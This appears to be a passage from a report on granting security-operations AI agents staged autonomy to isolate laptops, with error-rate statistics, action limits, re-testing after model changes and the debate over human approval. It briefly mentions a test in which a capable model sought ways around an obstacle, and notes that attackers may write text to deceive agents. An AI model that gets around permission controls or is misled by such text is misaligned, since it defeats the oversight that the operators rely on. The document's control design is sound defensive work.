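| Stage | What the team measures | Condition for moving up | Trigger for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Wrong actions, missed cases, wrong targets and missing steps, over several runs | Results within limits that the team set beforehand, and no forbidden action | A failure sends the agent back for repair |
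| Shadow mode | What the agent would have done on live cases, compared with analysts' independent verdicts | Enough live cases to rule out an unacceptable error rate | Clearly worse results than in the replay, or a forbidden choice |
| Reviewed proposals | Whether the action takes effect, how long reversal takes, and how many planted bad proposals reviewers reject | Every test of reversal succeeds in time, and independent checks confirm the error rate | A proposal outside the class, or an error rate above the limit |
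| Action with review of every case afterwards | Wrong actions, time until somebody reverses them, and disruption to staff | Enough cases to meet the final error limit | A failed reversal, an action outside the class, or more errors than the limit allows |
| Unattended action with audits | Errors in random samples, planted cases and complaints | No higher stage; a wider class starts again in shadow mode | Any of the triggers above, an overdue audit, or an expired grant |

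The fourth stage already counts as unattended action under the earlier definition, because nobody approves the action first. A person checks every case soon afterward in the fourth stage, but only a sample in the fifth.

Shadow mode provides better evidence about accuracy than reviewed proposals do. Analysts in shadow mode reach their verdicts without seeing the agent's, so automation bias can't inflate the agreement between them. Once analysts start approving proposals, a run of approvals may reflect automation bias more than the agent's accuracy. *Tips for Leaders* recommends having somebody recheck a sample of approved proposals. The approval stage is mainly useful for testing what can't be tested in shadow mode, such as whether a laptop really loses its connection and whether an analyst can restore it.

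Shadow mode has to be enforced through permissions. If an agent is able to isolate laptops but has been told not to, a single misreading could lead it to isolate one. The OpenAI test also showed that a capable model may look for ways around an obstacle, so the agent's account should have no access to the isolation command during shadow mode.

An agent should lose autonomy faster than it gains it, because a team needs dozens or hundreds of cases to establish a low error rate, but one action outside the permitted class shows that the controls have failed. *Tips for Leaders* also sets an expiry date on every grant of autonomy, after which the agent needs approval for its actions until a named person renews the grant. Organisations commonly stop auditing an agent because it seems to be working, and the expiry date protects against this neglect.

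An organisation can demote an agent only if its staff can take the work back. A SOC that depends on an agent like Agent B, which dismissed more than 9,000 alerts, can't hand all of that review back to its analysts overnight. It needs a smaller fallback, such as sending analysts every alert about administrator accounts and backup servers while the agent continues with routine logins. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test how their defences would continue if an AI tool failed. That test would also show whether a demotion is practical.

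### A worked case: isolating staff laptops

Suppose a company has 4,000 staff laptops. They produce 2,000 alerts a month, of which 20 come from infected laptops, one alert each. As before, isolating a clean laptop costs $500 and promptly isolating an infected one prevents $20,000 of damage, so the agent should isolate a laptop when the probability of infection exceeds 2.4%.

The company replays 80 past cases, half of them infections and half false alarms. The agent would have isolated 38 of the 40 infected laptops and one of the 40 healthy ones. This looks excellent, but healthy laptops are far more common in the live queue. At the same rates, the agent would isolate 19 infected laptops a month and about 50 healthy ones, so 72% of its isolations would be wrong. (The estimate is rough, because one error in 40 is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from under 0.1% to 13%.)

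Wrong isolations would cost about $25,000 a month and right ones would prevent $380,000 of damage, so on cost alone the agent should go ahead. But 50 staff a month would lose their connection for no reason, and the company's leaders will accept at most 2% of isolations being wrong, the upper end of the range Slankamenac suggested.

The company therefore tightens the rule so that the agent may isolate a laptop only if two different kinds of evidence agree, such as a malicious program running on the machine and a connection to a server that attackers are known to use. In a replay of fresh cases, the agent would have isolated 32 of 40 infected laptops and none of 40 healthy ones. It would still send the other eight infected laptops to analysts rather than dismiss them, but protecting them would take longer.

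At these rates, the stricter rule would have the agent promptly isolate 16 infected laptops a month instead of 19, giving up $60,000 of prevented damage to avoid at most $25,000 of wrong isolations. The rule is worthwhile only if wrong isolations cost more than about $1,200 each when there are 50 a month. That is plausible if staff begin to ignore or work around the security team, but the company should know that it is accepting more damage from infections to keep their cooperation.

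No errors on 40 healthy laptops can't show that the wrong share is below 2%, so the agent moves to shadow mode. By the zero-failure formula, the company needs 29 isolations without a wrong one to rule out a wrong share of 10%, 59 for 5% and 149 for 2%. At 16 isolations a month, it plans the following schedule:

| End of stage | Total isolations, none wrong | Wrong share ruled out | Time since shadow mode began |
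|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 29 | 10% | About 2 months |
| Reviewed proposals | 59 | 5% | About 4 months |
| Action with review of every case | 149 | 2% | About 9 months |

The company can combine cases from different stages only if the agent's configuration stays the same and the verdicts are equally reliable. Verdicts are easier to confirm for isolation, because a technician has to examine each isolated laptop anyway and can check whether it was infected. Several laptops infected through one phishing campaign should count as one case, which would lengthen the schedule.

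An agent whose isolations are wrong only 0.5% of the time has a 47% chance of completing 149 of them without an error. The company could instead decide at the start to allow one error in 236 isolations, which raises the agent's chance of passing to 67% but takes about 15 months. The company must not switch to the longer test after seeing an error.

The company should keep the approval stage short and collect most of its evidence while the agent acts and a person checks each case within, say, 15 minutes. While the agent waits for approval, delays on 16 infected laptops a month could cost up to $320,000. If 5% of isolations were wrong, the errors would cost less than $500 a month. Requiring all 149 cases before the first live isolation would leave laptops exposed for five more months.

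Before the agent's first live isolation, the company sets limits on what it may do:

- It may isolate ordinary staff laptops, but no servers and no machines that belong to administrators or incident responders.
- An isolated laptop keeps its connection to the management system, so an analyst can release it remotely.
- The agent may isolate at most three laptops in an hour and ten in a day.

The daily limit caps the cost of a faulty agent at $5,000, whereas isolating all 4,000 laptops would cost $2 million. With about 16 isolations in a normal month, the agent will rarely reach three in an hour by chance. If it does, either a serious attack is under way or the agent has gone wrong, so the system calls an analyst, who can raise the limit or stop the agent. An intruder could also use up the hourly limit by first triggering isolations on three unimportant laptops, which is another reason to call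 an analyst. The system that carries out the isolations, rather than the agent's instructions, should enforce all three limits.

After nine months without a wrong isolation, the company lets the agent act overnight with no analyst on duty to check each case. Technicians still examine the isolated laptops the next working day, so the company continues to learn of nearly every wrong isolation. Closing alerts gives no such feedback, so an agent that closed them would need paid audits of its dismissals for as long as it worked.

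The company also needs a rule for taking autonomy back. *Tips for Leaders* gives the example of reconsidering a grant when people have undone two of the agent's actions in a quarter. With 48 isolations a quarter, this works fairly well:

| True share of wrong isolations | Chance of two or more in a quarter |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 10% | 96% |

The rule would nearly always catch an agent that had become much worse and seldom flag a very good one. It would not suit a company with 500 isolations a quarter, where an agent that was wrong in 0.5% of them would trigger a review 71% of the time. The number of errors that triggers a review has to rise with the number of actions.

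The company should also track the share of infected laptops that the agent leaves for analysts, because counting wrong isolations won't reveal that the agent has started isolating too few laptops. In the replay, that share was one in five. A rise to one in two could mean that attackers have learned to avoid producing one of the two kinds of evidence.

### When the model or its tools change

Test results apply to the particular combination of model, instructions, tools and data tested. In the AIDA experiment, changing only the model greatly changed the FNR. A supplier that replaces the model behind a product may therefore invalidate the customer's error rates without changing anything the customer can see. *Tips for Leaders* recommends that buyers ask whether they will know when the model changes.

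Some evidence remains valid when the model changes, including how long an analyst takes to reconnect a laptop and whether the hourly limit works. Other changes invalidate different parts of the record.

| Change | Evidence it voids | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rates, confidence cut-offs and consistency | Full replay, hostile text, then shadow mode beside the old version |
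| New instructions | Error rates for every class they cover | Replay, including cases the old instructions handled well |
| New isolation tool | Targeting, limits and reversal | Isolation and release on spare laptops |
| New log format or data source | Searches and verdicts that depend on it | Planted attacks, to see whether the agent still finds them |
| New office or acquired company | Base rate and knowledge of normal activity | Shadow mode on the new machines |

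Changes to logs are easy to overlook because the agent itself hasn't changed. In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo of the security company BlueVoyant gives the example of an update to a third-party firewall that breaks the parser, the program that turns raw logs into searchable fields. An agent might then search for an intruder's address, find nothing and treat the empty result as evidence that nothing is wrong, as the agents in ALERT-BENCH did. Planted attacks can expose such a fault within a day.

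Frequent model changes could also keep an agent from finishing the path. The laptop schedule takes nine months, and a supplier may replace the model after six. Keeping the old version helps for a while, if the supplier allows it. The company can also run the new version in shadow mode while the old one keeps its authority, and ask analysts to review only the cases where the two disagree.

This comparison saves work but not much time. Suppose the new version is run on one month's 2,000 alerts and would isolate the same laptops as the old one. By the rule of three, it might still isolate an extra healthy laptop for up to 3 in every 2,000 alerts. That would mean up to three wrong isolations a month alongside 16 right ones, or up to 16% of all isolations.

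A replay of all the alerts from the past nine months is much faster. If the new version makes no extra isolations in 18,000 stored alerts, the limit falls to about one every three months, or a wrong share of 2%. The replay would cost about $2,000 at AIDA's 11 cents per alert. The company would have to store the harmless alerts as well as the incidents, along with the logs the agent could have searched at the time. A replay of old alerts can't test how the new version handles new kinds of attack or text that attackers write specifically to deceive it, so shadow mode is still necessary.

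The Australian Signals Directorate recommends being able to return to an earlier version of a model. The company can then withdraw a bad update without losing its agent.

### Approval, speed and consequence

Practitioners disagree about whether an agent should ever reach the last two stages. Petrillo thinks complete autonomy is the wrong goal and would keep humans in control of executing responses, because detection is noisy, information is scattered across many tools, and somebody has to explain the decision to senior managers when an incident becomes a business problem. Petrillo also considers the harm from false negatives unacceptably high. New Business reprints NCSC advice that gives some support to this caution. The NCSC says an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

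False negatives are a strong reason not to let an agent close alerts, but a weak reason not to let it isolate laptops, because the alert still goes to an analyst. Better reasons to require human approval for isolation are that one faulty agent can repeat its mistake across a whole company and that attackers can provoke containment to lock out the people who would stop them. Approval only helps if the approver catches the mistake, though, and most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through.

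Those who favour faster action cite current attacks. CISA reported on 30 November 2026 that it had responded to numerous incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, which use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. These tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) argues that a purely human response is too slow when an intrusion goes from first access to data theft within minutes.

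MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. In Prophet Security's survey, alerts waited an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picked them up. If both averages applied to the same company, approval would usually come too late to protect the credentials. Elastic and Prophet Security both sell tools that they say will shorten the wait. John Harmon of Elastic says that human-speed processes alone can't counter machine-speed intrusions, but he would still keep people in charge of critical decisions.

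The examples that demand the fastest responses have little bearing on these agents. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* describes an electricity grid that may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, before any person could decide. A language model needs seconds or minutes per alert, so it would also be too slow. Such a grid needs fixed rules that engineers have tested in advance.

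Response speed also depends on more than who approves an action. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. He recommends having less to defend by removing services, credentials and connections that people don't need. The NCSC expects AI and agentic defence to eventually become the best answer to these attacks, but it puts basic security first while those programmes mature, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

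An organisation's loss from waiting for approval depends on how long the wait is. Suppose an analyst on the day shift answers within two minutes, so that immediate isolation prevents only $1,000 of extra damage instead of $20,000. The threshold for acting without approval then rises from 2.4% to 500 / 1,500, or 33%. At night, when nobody might look for hours, the lower threshold applies. A company could reasonably require approval for doubtful cases during the day and let the agent handle them alone at night.

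A third group would base an agent's authority on the consequences of each action. Slankamenac told IT-Online that an agent could isolate a single computer with little or no approval, but that its authority should narrow as actions become harder to reverse, reach further or change who has access to what. Some actions should be off limits, and business leaders would decide which processes nobody may interrupt. Bugal takes a similar view and would accept some reversible precautions before an investigation is complete, such as preventing a user from opening new sessions.

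This approach fits the cost rules best, but it depends on judging consequences correctly. Chismon's NCSC article *One does not simply defend agentically* repeats a maxim that all defensive problems are political. The owner of a sales system and the security team may disagree in good faith about what an hour offline would cost, and attackers don't have to settle such questions before they act.

Evidence with few innocent explanations can narrow the disagreement. The NCSC recommends placing tripwires, such as fake credentials, where no legitimate user would go. A laptop that uses a fake credential is much more likely to be compromised than one that has merely behaved oddly, so an agent could isolate it with few false alarms. NCSC Ireland expects current attack tools to trigger such traps because they are built for speed more than stealth, although that may change as their developers adapt.

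The argument over approval is mostly about containment, but agents already have considerable authority to dismiss alerts. Bugal says that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in Sophos's managed service, which has over 60,000 customers. Several systems assess each case, and uncertain cases may go to a senior analyst, but PCQuest gives no false negative rate for cases closed without a senior analyst. A wrongly closed alert does far more harm than a wrongly isolated laptop, so an organisation whose analysts can check either containment or dismissals, but not both, should have them check dismissals.
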